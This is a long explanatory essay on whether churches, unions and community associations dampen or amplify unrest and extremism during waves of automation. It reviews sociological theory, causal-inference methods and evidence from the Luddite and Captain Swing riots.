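# Churches, unions and community organizations as buffers against unrest during rapid automation

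## The question, the institutions and the kinds of shock

Churches, trade unions and local associations have been through several waves of sudden job loss, from the mechanization of English textile work in the early nineteenth century to the import competition and industrial robots of recent decades. Researchers disagree about how these organizations affected their members. Some think the organizations steadied members who had lost their work, while others think they gave angry people a ready-made structure, with a hall, a treasurer and a list of addresses. The disagreement matters again because many people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over much paid work within a few years. If that happens, will these organizations lower the risk of unrest, raise it, or make no difference?

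Unrest means collective disruption outside routine politics, from riots and sabotage to political violence. Extremism means support for movements that reject democratic rules or accept violence against opponents. An institution acts as a buffer if a given economic shock produces less of either than it would without the institution, and as an amplifier if the same shock produces more. The definition holds the shock constant because a town with many chapels may be quiet only because its mills never closed.

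Congregations and clubs are worth studying even where unemployment insurance exists, mostly because a job supplies more than money. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people without ordinary employment, including the unemployed, retirees and lottery winners. Losing a job against one's will damages mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income explains, and the damage grows the longer a person stays out of work. Yet unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age and are called retired instead of unemployed, even though neither their income nor their routine has changed.

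Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India and grouped the workers by what they mainly get out of their jobs. About a quarter (26%) work chiefly for pay and benefits. A third mainly value the purpose, the learning or the sense of contributing, 23% the company of other people and 17% the recognition. A fifth said they would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary. The offer was hypothetical, and the survey doesn't show that a choir or a prayer group could replace what people lose with a job. But it does suggest that material relief (cash, credit, insurance or public benefits) would make up for only part of that loss.

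### What the institutions share and where they differ

A meaning-making institution is a lasting organization, such as a church, union, lodge or club, that gives members a shared account of their lives, a role and regular company. Members learn why hard times come and how a decent person acts in them. Even in a small role, such as shop steward, deacon or keeper of the hall key, a member has someone relying on them every week. Most of these organizations also practice mutual aid, such as strike funds, burial clubs or hot meals for families in trouble.

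*Religion and Economic Development* (Becker, Panin and colleagues, 2025) defines religion as a group's shared beliefs, activities and institutions based on a relationship with the supernatural, which makes it a social activity as well as a private faith. It describes two ways economists model a church: as a club, where paying members get benefits that tie them to it, or as a platform, where members produce much of what the others come for. On the platform view, leaving is hard because a person loses the other members as well as the services. This gives the organization a good deal of power over its members, which leaders can use to calm them or rouse them. The same logic seems to fit a union branch or a bowling league.

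Hertel-Fernandez (2024) treats unions as civic associations too, and uses surveys and interviews to study how they engage members whose conservative views conflict with some of the union's politics. But a union also bargains with an employer and can stop work if bargaining fails, so its members have a named opponent and a practiced, lawful way of fighting. A congregation normally has neither, but its members rarely all depend on one employer, and it still has a reason to meet after a plant closure takes away some of its income. Lodges, sports clubs and choirs are even less connected to the workplace, and many have no view about the economy.

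Social capital is the networks, trust and habits of cooperation that come from belonging to groups. Bonding ties join people who are alike, bridging ties cross social groups, and linking ties connect ordinary people with those who hold power. *Breaking Down Social Capital* (2025), a community development bulletin from the University of North Carolina School of Government, lists funders, elected officials and state agencies as examples of those who hold power. In a town with one mill, for example, the weavers' union creates bonding ties among weavers, while a football club creates bridging ties between weavers, shopkeepers and a few foremen. If the union secretary can reach the mayor by telephone, the weavers also have a linking tie.

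None of these ties is good by definition, since even an armed militia may have strong bonding ties. This is a problem for historians, who often have no membership lists and instead use association density, the number of clubs and societies in a town relative to its population. That measure doesn't show whether a club mixes classes or exists to keep people out.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

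People who lose their work, or fear losing it, can react in at least five ways, and a study that measures only one may miss the others.

Some people withdraw. They stop going out, drink, take drugs or, at worst, kill themselves. Researchers track the most extreme cases as deaths of despair, which *Perceptions of Diseases of Despair* defines as deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcohol-related liver disease. Automation appears to contribute to these deaths. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews work by O'Brien and colleagues (2022) that linked exposure to automation with deaths from overdose and suicide. The effects were larger in manufacturing areas, and there were hints that generous unemployment insurance reduced them.

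Others turn to lawful protest and ordinary politics. They strike, march, petition and vote. These are normal parts of democracy, even when they are loud, and don't count as unrest. Radical voting is a separate category because it is defined by whom people vote for. People do it in private, and it requires neither courage nor organization. Scholars often use votes for radical-right parties as a proxy for extremism, but it is an imperfect one, since many of those voters want to punish a government and don't object to democratic rules.

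A riot needs little organization, but it does need a trigger. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes tensions that build over a long period until something, such as a report about a threatening outsider, sets off violence, and gives the British riots of 2024 as a recent case. Job loss would add to the slow buildup, so a place could suffer a severe shock and see no riot for years. Organized political violence, by contrast, takes money, planning and recruits who can keep secrets, all of which an existing organization can supply.

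One institution can push these outcomes in opposite directions, and American churches are an example. Many states once had "blue laws", which restricted work and trade, typically on Sunday mornings. When states repealed them, church had to compete with shopping and paid shifts. Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom (2023), in *Opiates of the Masses?*, used the repeals to study mortality. Weekly attendance among middle-aged Americans fell by 5 to 10 percent and deaths of despair rose by two per 100,000 people, according to Notre Dame News' *Upward trend in deaths of despair linked to drop in religious participation*. Other researchers used the same repeals to study elections, and found that voter turnout fell by about a percentage point. So churchgoing seems to have lowered despair and raised political participation, and a congregation that helps laid-off workers cope may also make them easier to mobilize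 politically.

Union membership is also associated with political participation. The Journalist's Resource, summarizing a study by Kerrissey and Schofer, reports that union members were 18% more likely than non-members to vote in presidential elections in American data from 1973 to 1994. *Labor Unions and Non-member Political Protest Mobilization in the United States* reports that the same study also found members significantly more likely to protest. If every protest counts as unrest, unions will appear to amplify unrest even before any riots are examined.

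### Kinds of shock, and the missing test

When machines replaced hand trades, the losses fell on particular crafts and could continue for decades. A financial crisis hits jobs, savings and credit at once across most of a country. A trade shock, a rapid loss of local jobs or earnings from new import competition, can empty one town's factories while barely affecting the next town. Displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software, may follow any of these patterns. National totals can hide displacement. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* points out that a country may still see serious social disruption when its overall employment holds steady. The harm is worse where losses cluster in one region.

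*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) measures the possible size of an AI shock by the fall in the labor share, the part of income that goes to workers. In the world's corporate sector, that share fell by about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, and past changes of this kind have been roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. A one-point fall caused by AI would therefore match five to ten years of past change. The paper's largest scenario, a ten-point fall, is about double the decline from 1975 to 2012. The paper presents its scenarios as illustrations of what different amounts of automation would mean and makes no claim about which is likely.

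Researchers can't yet test the question on AI itself, because they would need places where AI had put many people out of work and similar places where it hadn't, with strong and weak institutions in both groups. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that US layoffs remain historically low and that the effects so far have appeared in stagnant hiring. Researchers can only survey people about their expectations. Jacobs found no significant link between expecting AI to replace one's job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, but this reveals little about what the same people would do after losing their jobs. The evidence therefore has to come from earlier shocks, and its strength depends on how well researchers can interpret them.

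### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

The simplest method is to compare towns that suffered the same slump and see whether the ones with more churches had fewer riots. But towns with many churches may also be older, smaller or more rural, and any of those things might prevent riots. Causation can also run backwards, since people may find it easier to start clubs where life is already peaceful. Neighboring towns also resemble each other, and Becker and colleagues warn that when the resemblance is strong enough, standard corrections fail and two unrelated things can appear to have a significant link.

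A natural experiment gets around some of this by using an event outside people's control. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Nobel Prize's popular account of that year's economics award, gives an example from schooling. American men born in the 1930s earned about 7% more for each extra year of education, but perhaps talented people both study longer and earn more. Angrist and Krueger therefore used birthdays, which are a matter of chance. Children born in the same calendar year start school together and may leave at 16 or 17, so those born in January can leave with less schooling than those born in December. By comparing people born early and late in the year, Angrist and Krueger estimated that an extra year of education raised earnings by 9%.

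The birthday in that study is an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Researchers measure how much the instrument changes the cause, then divide its effect on the outcome by that amount. The repeal of a Sunday law can serve as an instrument for churchgoing in the same way, but it may also affect deaths by another route. Some repeals may have brought Sunday alcohol sales, and drinking can kill people whether or not church attendance falls. The Economist's *Power of the pew* allows that this may account for some of the deaths but notes that the biggest increase came from suicides. That weakens the alcohol explanation but doesn't rule it out, because alcohol plays a part in suicide too. The estimate also covers only people whose behavior the event changed, in this case those who stopped going to church once the shops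 opened. It doesn't measure the effect of churchgoing on devout people who kept attending.

Studies of trade and robots mostly rely on a shift-share measure of exposure. It combines a place's mix of industries (the shares) with what happened to each industry nationally (the shifts):

*exposure = (share in industry 1 × shift in industry 1) + (share in industry 2 × shift in industry 2) + …*

Suppose a town has 20% of its workers in furniture and 5% in toys, and imports grow by $3,000 per worker in furniture and $8,000 in toys. The town's exposure to import growth is 0.20 × $3,000 plus 0.05 × $8,000, or $1,000 per worker. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) uses the work of Autor and colleagues (2013) on Chinese imports as its leading example. Autor's team worried that domestic conditions might be driving American imports, so they built an instrument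 from the growth of Chinese imports in other countries.

Such a measure is trustworthy if there are many industry shifts that are as good as random, or if places with different industries were on parallel paths until the shock came. When only factories face imports, the measure also partly reflects how much manufacturing a place has. Unions tended to be strong in factory towns, so anyone using this measure to study unions has to account separately for the size of the manufacturing sector.

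Researchers often report results in standard deviations, which measure how far scores typically lie from their average. In Jacobs's survey, people who work mainly for pay rated AI's likely effect on politics 0.19 standard deviations more negatively than average. If scores follow a bell curve, that modest shift would move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered from least to most negative, to about 58th place.

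A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly over years, so researchers can see whether a worker's anger came before or after the layoff. A one-off survey can't show this, and gloomy people may simply expect the worst from AI, as Jacobs acknowledges. Chan and colleagues put more trust in panels and in studies of mass layoffs and plant closures, because a closure puts cheerful and gloomy workers alike out of work.

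Even with all these tools, the buffer question is harder than it looks, because it concerns a combination of two things. In its simplest form the test is:

*unrest = a + b × shock + c × institutions + d × (shock × institutions)*

The key number is *d*. If it is negative, the same shock brings less unrest where institutions are stronger, so they look like buffers; if it is positive, they look like amplifiers. A good shift-share design can make the shock close to random, but it doesn't make the strength of institutions random. People built chapels and union halls where they had money, a grievance or coal to mine, and any of those might also explain how the town behaved when jobs disappeared. Sunday-law repeals are valuable because they are among the very few events that changed the institution itself.

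## Theories of why organized communities calm unrest or spread it

Sociologists have argued for more than a century about whether organized communities restrain their members or help them revolt. Émile Durkheim and his followers thought that people riot when the social ties that restrain them break. Charles Tilly and other scholars of the 1970s thought that people need such ties to revolt, because they can only do it together. In Durkheim's view, a town with strong churches and unions should react to a wave of layoffs more quietly than a town with weaker ones, while in Tilly's view it should be better prepared to fight.

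### Why attachment might keep people calm

Durkheim wrote while France was industrializing. In *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893, English translation 1933), he argued that people who live and work alike tend to share beliefs, and that those beliefs restrain them. As work splits into narrower trades, the old beliefs weaken, and a new sense of depending on one another is slow to form. Durkheim called the result anomie. Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) describes anomie as the gap between how far a society has divided up its work and how far it regulates relations between people. When this gap exists, people no longer know what they can reasonably expect from life. Durkheim thought a boom could cause anomie as easily as a slump, because sudden wealth removes the old limits on what people want.

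Durkheim's remedy was the occupational group, or corporation, a modern version of the guild. It would bring together the employers and workers of one trade, set rules for them, help members in trouble and give them company. Hawkins (1994) shows that Durkheim's ideas about these groups changed considerably over his life, so he left no single plan for them. The idea is also difficult to apply to automation, because a group built on a trade loses its basis when the trade disappears.

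Alexis de Tocqueville had reached a similar view in *Democracy in America*, drawing on his travels in the United States in the 1830s. He argued that an aristocrat holds many dependents together, but democratic citizens are equal and individually weak, so they have to build such ties themselves by forming associations. He thought civil and political associations affect public order differently. Civil associations, such as trading companies, deter revolution because their members are busy with projects that need public peace. Political associations can endanger the state. He thought they stir a country up in the short run but may steady it over the long run, since members learn how a large group keeps order and how to give way to a common purpose.

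He also warned governments that if they ban political associations, harmless civil ones will become rare too, because people will grow wary of joining anything. But his account of why Americans kept the peace depends on their being busy and having something to lose, and a worker whose factory has just closed is less busy and has less to lose.

The most direct argument that organized communities calm unrest is mass society theory, which William Kornhauser set out after Nazism and Stalinism in *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959). He argued that mass movements draw most of their recruits from people with the fewest ties to the social order. People with close ties to a parish or craft union hear political appeals in the company of others and have a settled place to defend, while those without such ties are open to a distant leader who offers both a cause and a community.

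Encyclopedia.com's *Mass Society* (2018) reprints Kornhauser's own summary of the theory, in which not every large organization protects people. A union that deals with its members only through head office, and ignores the friendships among them, leaves them nearly as exposed as before. Counting union members or registered clubs could therefore be a poor way to measure protection. Besides rootless people, Kornhauser identifies a second group of likely recruits to mass movements, people who still belong to local communities and resent big cities, big business and big government. This makes the theory harder to test, because finding either group among a movement's recruits would appear to confirm it.

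### Why isolated people rarely revolt

Much of the evidence goes against mass society theory. Richard Hamilton, whose critique appears alongside Kornhauser's summary in *Mass Society*, writes that research has contradicted virtually all its major claims. Most migrants follow relatives and friends, move short distances and make new friends when they arrive, which undermines the picture of modern cities as crowds of lonely strangers. Learning how lonely people behave requires separate evidence about who joined extremist movements. In interwar Germany, the Nazi Party recruited faster in towns with many clubs, roughly the opposite of what Kornhauser's theory predicts.

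Tilly instead starts with what a group needs to act. He defines organization as shared identity multiplied by personal networks, so a group that lacks either one has no organization. "All Brazilians" share a strong identity but mostly don't know one another, so they score low. A local branch of a printers' union scores high on both. A thousand laid-off workers who share a grievance but have never met are hardly a group by his definition.

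Even people who know each other may stay home from a protest. Tilly summarizes the economist Mancur Olson's argument that everyone enjoys the gains of a successful protest whether or not they took part. Suppose a march would win each of 1,000 workers $500 in severance pay. Marching costs each of them $50, and one more marcher raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each worker would then spend $50 to raise their own expected severance by 50 cents. Olson's answer was that organizations reward those who take part or punish those who don't. Examples include strike pay and the disapproval of people they will see again at church.

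Tilly's historical example is Marx's account of France in 1848, in which the peasants were miserable but scattered and mostly took no part in the revolution. Tilly corrects Marx here, because landowning peasants were heavily involved in the armed resistance to Louis Napoleon's coup in 1851, so living scattered makes revolt harder but does not rule it out.

Anthony Oberschall (1970), in *Group Violence*, offers a comparison closer to automation, dividing the working people of industrializing European cities into three groups. Skilled artisans were losing their livelihoods to new methods of production, wage workers in growing industries were doing better over the long run, and unskilled migrants had recently come from the countryside. The artisans were the most prominent in disturbances, although on Kornhauser's account the migrants should have been the most dangerous. Oberschall explains that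 the artisans could mobilize fast because their trades had a tradition of association and collective action. The migrants took less part because they were too close to hunger to risk protest, and some even joined the Mobile Guard, the force that fought the workers of Paris in 1848. Oberschall doesn't present this as a rigorous test, and the artisans also had the most to lose. Because they had both a strong grievance and organization, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the unrest.

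By the 1980s this approach, usually called mobilization theory, had largely displaced the older one among specialists. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, describe how the protests of the 1960s prompted the change. The new movements were plainly political, and theories about alienated individuals explained them poorly. Some mobilization theorists even treated discontent as roughly constant and explained protest by the supply of money, staff and allies. Jenkins (1983), in *Resource mobilization theory and the study of social movements*, gave discontent some role but argued that whether people mobilize depends mainly on group organization.

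The two traditions also disagree about whether unrest should rise along with other kinds of misery. As Tilly points out, Durkheim's account implies that suicide, crime, violence and protest should rise together, because they share a cause. Abdul Lodhi and Tilly (1973) found little sign of this in nineteenth-century France, where collective violence didn't follow crime or the pace of urban growth. The American Sunday-law repeals offer similar evidence, since deaths of despair rose after them while voter turnout fell. Durkheim may still have been right that isolation leads to despair, even if it doesn't lead to rebellion.

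### More protest, fewer deaths

Mobilization theory is better at explaining whether people act than whether they act peacefully or violently, though the second question matters more to anyone worried about riots. Walder (2009), in *Political Sociology and Social Movements*, notes that the field moved away from asking why some movements turn peaceful and others violent, and concentrated on how grievances become group action.

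Oberschall proposed that the less organized the two sides are, the more likely violence becomes and the more people it hurts. By organization he means leaders whom the rank and file recognize and obey. His main example is Russia in 1917. In February, a largely leaderless week of strikes and bread protests brought down the Tsar, with 1,315 casualties. In October, a disciplined party took power with about a dozen deaths. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first includes the wounded. More importantly, the October takeover led to a civil war that killed millions, so counting only the deaths on the day makes the organized party look far less violent than it was.

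Oberschall's comparison of the forces sent into Detroit during the 1967 riot is more convincing. Police and National Guard troops panicked, fired thousands of rounds and killed 27 to 30 people. Well-led paratroopers fired 201 rounds and killed one person. The paratroopers may have had quieter streets to patrol, but in most of the confrontations Oberschall reviews, the authorities caused the bulk of the casualties. A death toll therefore reflects the conduct of the police as much as that of the crowd, and a town with strong unions might look violent or peaceful depending on who commanded the troops.

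If Oberschall is right, strong organizations could lead to more lawful protests but less unrest in the strict sense, and fewer deaths. He makes an exception for groups that set out to overthrow a government by force, because good organization prolongs the fighting. He also expects trouble where a protest movement has split into factions, because rival leaders can't speak for everyone or hold everyone back.

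### Insurance, strict rules and a voice

These arguments rely on four mechanisms, each of which can calm unrest or spread it: mutual insurance, a channel for complaints and bargaining, status and purpose, and coordination under leaders.

The simplest theory is that these organizations calm unrest by providing mutual insurance. Members pay in while they have work and draw help when they don't. A family that can pay the rent has less reason to do something desperate, and a member who depends on the fund has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run it. But the fund is weakest when many members lose their jobs at once, as can happen during rapid automation. Suppose 100 machinists each pay $10 a week while employed. If five lose their jobs, the other 95 put in $950 a week, which gives each unemployed member $190. If half lose their jobs, the fund collects $500 a week for 50 people,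 or $10 each. A national union or a church with branches elsewhere can bring in money from places without layoffs, but a purely local club can't. A fund can also prolong a dispute, because strikers who can draw on it can hold out longer.

Any such fund also attracts people who want help but don't want to contribute. The economist Laurence Iannaccone used this problem in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) to explain why some religious groups make demands that look pointless to outsiders, such as odd clothing, strict diets or a ban on dancing. In his version of the club model, each member's benefit depends on how much the others put in. For example, hymns sound better when more members come to sing, and a sick member needs neighbors who turn up to help.

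Suppose belonging is worth $100 a week to a devoted member and $40 to a casual one. A rule that costs everyone the equivalent of $50 a week leaves the devoted member $50 ahead and the casual one $10 behind, so the casual member leaves. The rule produces nothing in itself, but the members who remain are those who contribute, which makes membership more valuable to each of them. Strict rules also make life outside less attractive, so members spend more of their time and effort inside.

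Strict groups should become relatively more attractive when jobs disappear, because their rules cost unemployed people less in lost wages. A ban on Saturday work, for example, costs someone with no job nothing. Iannaccone's model explains why members of strict groups are so committed, but not what they are committed to. Eli Berman and David Laitin (2008) applied the model to armed groups, which need members who won't defect or inform and can screen for them the way strict congregations screen for reliable volunteers. They found that radical religious groups that also provided local services were deadlier than comparable groups that didn't.

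Organizations can also calm unrest by giving people a channel for voice, or complaint. Tilly takes this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that people let down by an organization can leave, complain or wait loyally for improvement. Laid-off workers often can't easily move away, because they have a house nobody wants to buy and parents nearby, so they can complain or put up with their situation. An organization turns hundreds of separate complaints into a few demands that an employer or a mayor could meet. Its leaders negotiate and, if they reach a deal, persuade members to accept it. A crowd without leaders can't manage this last step, because nobody can promise on its behalf that it will go home.

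All of this depends on authorities who are willing to talk. Oberschall proposes that violence is less likely when the authorities recognize a protest group by accepting its right to protest and negotiating with its representatives in good faith. He uses Russia in 1905 to show what can happen when they don't. Father Georgy Gapon, a priest, led a workers' association in St. Petersburg that the police had tolerated because they hoped it would keep workers away from revolutionaries. After trying official channels without success, Gapon led an enormous procession of unarmed workers, in their Sunday clothes and singing hymns, to hand the Tsar a petition. Troops attacked it, and Oberschall puts the toll at about 1,000. The massacre set off that year's revolution, so by refusing to listen, the authorities helped make the association spread the unrest they had hoped it would contain.

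### Does a sense of purpose protect people?

A laid-off worker who is still treasurer of the union branch has some standing left and will hesitate to lose it by rioting. But leaders can also teach members that honor comes from fighting. In their significance-quest theory, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argue that people need to feel that they matter, and that humiliation or failure makes this need urgent. Whether someone then turns to violence depends on a narrative that presents violence as a way to matter and a network of people who believe it. On this theory, a layoff may make the need urgent, but other people have to supply the narrative and the network.

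Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2017) tested the idea on records of 1,496 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. They compared those who had used violence with those who hadn't. Economic setbacks and social setbacks such as rejection independently predicted violence. Having radicalized friends also predicted it, but having radicalized relatives did not.

Everyone in these records was already an offender, so the study can't be used to estimate how often ordinary layoffs lead to violence. Surely they almost never do. If a layoff doubled the risk from one in 100,000 to two, 99,998 of every 100,000 laid-off workers would still not turn violent. The records also come from public sources such as news reports and court papers. Reporters probably look harder for failures in the life of a bomber than in the life of someone who chained himself to a gate, which could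 explain some of the difference.

*The Road to Extremism* (Webber and colleagues, 2018) proposes that humiliation makes people unsure of themselves, that this uncertainty makes them want firm answers, and that extremist ideas appeal because they offer such answers. Surveys of imprisoned militants in the Philippines and Sri Lanka and experiments with American participants fitted this sequence. The surveys show only a correlation, and since prison is itself humiliating, the feelings may have come after the extremism. The experiments address that problem, but they measured agreement on a questionnaire rather than behaviour.

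Later studies supported the theory and showed that the people around a person matter. In surveys from Sri Lanka, Morocco and Indonesia, Jasko and colleagues (2020) found that the desire for significance was more closely connected with support for political violence in radical settings than in moderate ones. If that holds for job loss, people equally hurt by it could respond quite differently in a moderate parish than in an extremist cell. Schumpe and colleagues (2020) found that people who lacked meaning in life were more inclined to seek thrills, and through that to support political violence. In their last experiment, thrill-seekers supported extreme methods less after the researchers showed them a peaceful but exciting activist group. A dull alternative had less effect, so community organizations that hope to compete with violent groups may need to be exciting as well as peaceful.

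Nearly all of this work relies on questionnaires, which is a weakness because approving of violence is easy and very few of those who approve ever act. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) therefore argue that radical opinions and radical acts need separate explanations. The experiments give fair evidence that purpose and company affect what people are willing to endorse, but there is much less evidence that they prevent attacks.

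### How leaders can stop a riot or start one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a riot can depend on a few people. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose a crowd of 100 people has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without any encouragement. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

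Now suppose that the 20 people with thresholds from 20 to 39 belong to a union, and its leaders tell them to stay out. The riot grows as before until it reaches 20 people. The next person who is free to join has a threshold of 40, sees only 20 rioters and does not join. The other 80 people never take part, although only 20 of them belong to the union.

Holding back just the person with threshold 20 would also have stopped the riot at 20 people, but a single stranger arriving from the next town would have brought the number to 21 and restarted the chain. With the whole union standing aside, it would take 20 strangers, so the organization's size gives the town a margin of safety.

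If one person in the same crowd had a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first rioter would break a window and nobody would be willing to join. Although the two crowds differ only in that one threshold, a reporter would describe the first as a mob and the second as decent citizens watching a vandal.

If the same union of 20 joins all at once on its leaders' orders, there are 21 rioters. That is more than enough for the 19 others with low thresholds to join, which brings the total to 40. The person with threshold 40 joins next, then the person with threshold 41, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

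| Crowd | What the union's 20 members do | Final number of rioters |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | Decide for themselves | 100 |
| Thresholds 0 to 99 | Stay out together | 20 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Decide for themselves | 1 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Join together | 100 |

A union's leaders can turn it from calming unrest to spreading it, even if its members and discipline stay the same. This is a serious problem for studies that only count a town's organizations, because the effects in towns where leaders calmed people and in towns where they roused them could cancel out in the average.

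The example is dramatic partly because its thresholds are evenly spaced, which real thresholds aren't. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is just below about 12.2, the riot stalls at around six people. When it is slightly higher, nearly everyone joins. So even in a more realistic crowd, a small difference in the spread of thresholds can change the outcome greatly, and a forecaster who knew the average level of anger exactly could still be badly wrong.

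The model is a simplification in which everyone sees everyone else and every rioter counts equally. Pamela Oliver writes that actions influence later ones through communication networks and the mass media, and that they can also change beliefs or how a group is organized. A friend's arrest could raise one person's threshold and lower another's. The example also assumes that members obey, but the 20 who stayed out might have joined their neighbors anyway, and many of the 20 who joined might have refused.

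Leaders are also not free to choose as they like. Tilly cites the sociologist Robert Michels, who argued that running a complex organization gives its managers interests of their own. A union with a building, a pension fund and a legal right to bargain could lose all of them in one night of unrest, so its officers are likely to be cautious. A new group with no property has less to lose. If so, an organization's age and wealth may predict its leaders' choice better than its beliefs do, though the threshold model provides no evidence on this.

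### Calming a grievance and resolving it

People may stop protesting because someone has dealt with the cause, or because they have become able to bear it. An organization can resolve a grievance by changing the wage, the law or the terms of the layoff, or it can calm people without changing any of these.

Marx objected that religion calms people by making a bad situation tolerable, so the situation lasts. In an essay from the 1840s he called it the opium of the people, meaning a painkiller as well as a drug. He wrote that religious suffering is both an expression of real suffering and a protest against it. The historian E. P. Thompson later brought a similar charge against Methodism in industrial England. Hamilton finds the same tendency in early mass society theory, which conservatives used to argue that people should accept their traditional rulers because the alternative would be worse.

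In the third book of *The Division of Labor*, Durkheim wrote that, as ancient peoples needed a common faith to unite them, "so we need justice." He thought that a division of labor forced on people would keep producing conflict. A shared creed alone would not hold such a society together.

The best reply to Marx is that the ties that console people also help them win concessions. Oberschall credits the right to collective bargaining, limits on working hours and restrictions on child labor with making industrial conflict more peaceful. Workers had to organize and strike for much of this, so some disruption came before the calm. He adds that recognition alone lowers the risk of violence only temporarily, and that the risk rises again if talks bring no real concessions.

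Paris in 1848 shows how quickly unrest can rise. After the February revolution, workers gained a government commission on labor and national workshops that employed them during a depression. In June the government closed the workshops and told the workers to join the army, drain marshes or stay in Paris without pay. Workers then built barricades. They had lost both a channel for their demands and their material relief, so the episode can't show which loss mattered more.

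This distinction is hard for researchers to observe, because a town that won good severance pay and a town where prayer made people patient will both appear quiet, and both have a buffer by the definition used here. To tell them apart, researchers have to record what people received as well as what they refrained from doing. It may also help to study what happens after the organization closes, because an unresolved grievance could come back.

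Grievances may be hardest to resolve for people whom machines replace. Wage workers in growing industries could win concessions because their employers needed them back at work. The artisans in Oberschall's account asked for a return to the old limits on competition and for controls on prices and wages. Governments refused because these demands conflicted with how the economy was changing. The artisans were well organized and had a clear grievance, but they could no longer threaten to withhold work that a machine would do.

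## Chapels, mutual aid and machine-breaking in industrial England

Between 1811 and 1831, English workers who were losing their trades to machines could rarely win by striking, and they broke machines instead. England at the time had many chapels, trade clubs and burial societies, and it gave its poor more public relief than any state on the Continent. It had no revolution in these years, and historians still disagree about whether its institutions prevented one.

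### Stocking frames and threshing machines

The Luddite attacks began in 1811 in Nottinghamshire, where framework knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames. The knitters mostly objected to employers who cut pay and used wide frames to make cheap, shoddy goods. Bands of men smashed those employers' frames at night in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd, and often left other frames alone. In 1812 the attacks spread to Lancashire, where crowds attacked power looms, and to Yorkshire. The Yorkshire croppers, skilled men who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, were losing work to shearing machines. They tried and failed to take a defended mill at Rawfolds, and a few of them later shot a mill owner dead. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The last burst of attacks came in 1816, when raiders wrecked a lace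 factory in Loughborough.

The Luddites faced a war and a trade slump as well as new machinery, so it is hard to say how much the machinery mattered. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) points out that in 1811 the Orders in Council, Britain's wartime restrictions on trade, had brought some trades almost to a standstill. Thompson also argues that the bitterest conflicts of the period were often less about wages than about custom, independence and security.

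The Swing riots of 1830–1831 are much better suited to that question, because they took place across thousands of farming parishes, some with threshing machines and some without. The machines separated grain from its husk, which laborers had done by hand with a flail, and this work could supply up to half of their winter income. Rioters destroyed the machines, burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who managed poor relief and sent threatening letters signed by a mythical Captain Swing, according to an account reprinted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019). The army eventually put the riots down. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them.

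Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm was for sale, and added the machines listed in official farm surveys. They then matched these with records of the riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

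Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the comparison could understate the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for the presence of machines. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and English farmers tended to grow it on lighter soils. Parishes with heavy clay should then have had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the laborers' anger. Before 1830, parishes with heavy and light soils had similar levels of unrest and spent similar amounts on poor relief.

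A parish with only heavy soil had about 0.033 fewer recorded machines and about 0.214 fewer riots than one with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives roughly 6.5 extra riots per machine. That seems far too many, since the average parish had 0.3 riots and the simple comparison without the instrument gives only about 0.4 per machine.

Machines missing from the records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes (11%) had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records missed the same share of machines everywhere, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per actual machine. The figure of 6.5 also depends on the assumption that soil affected riots only through machines, and wheat districts may have differed from others in unrecorded ways. Even so, this is strong evidence that labor-saving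 machines caused unrest, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because laborers near a town could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Another job, or a little income from elsewhere, may therefore have acted as a buffer, but these comparisons don't use the soil instrument, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

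Machines help explain where the riots happened, but the riots also spread from parish to parish. Aidt, Leon-Ablan and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, followed 10,335 parishes for 40 weeks, comparing each parish with itself from week to week so that lasting features such as soil or poverty couldn't explain the result. One riot within ten kilometers raised the number of riots in a parish by more than 50%. News of the riots traveled between neighbors and through fairs, while being near a coach stop or a newspaper made no detectable difference. Arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but not in surrounding ones.

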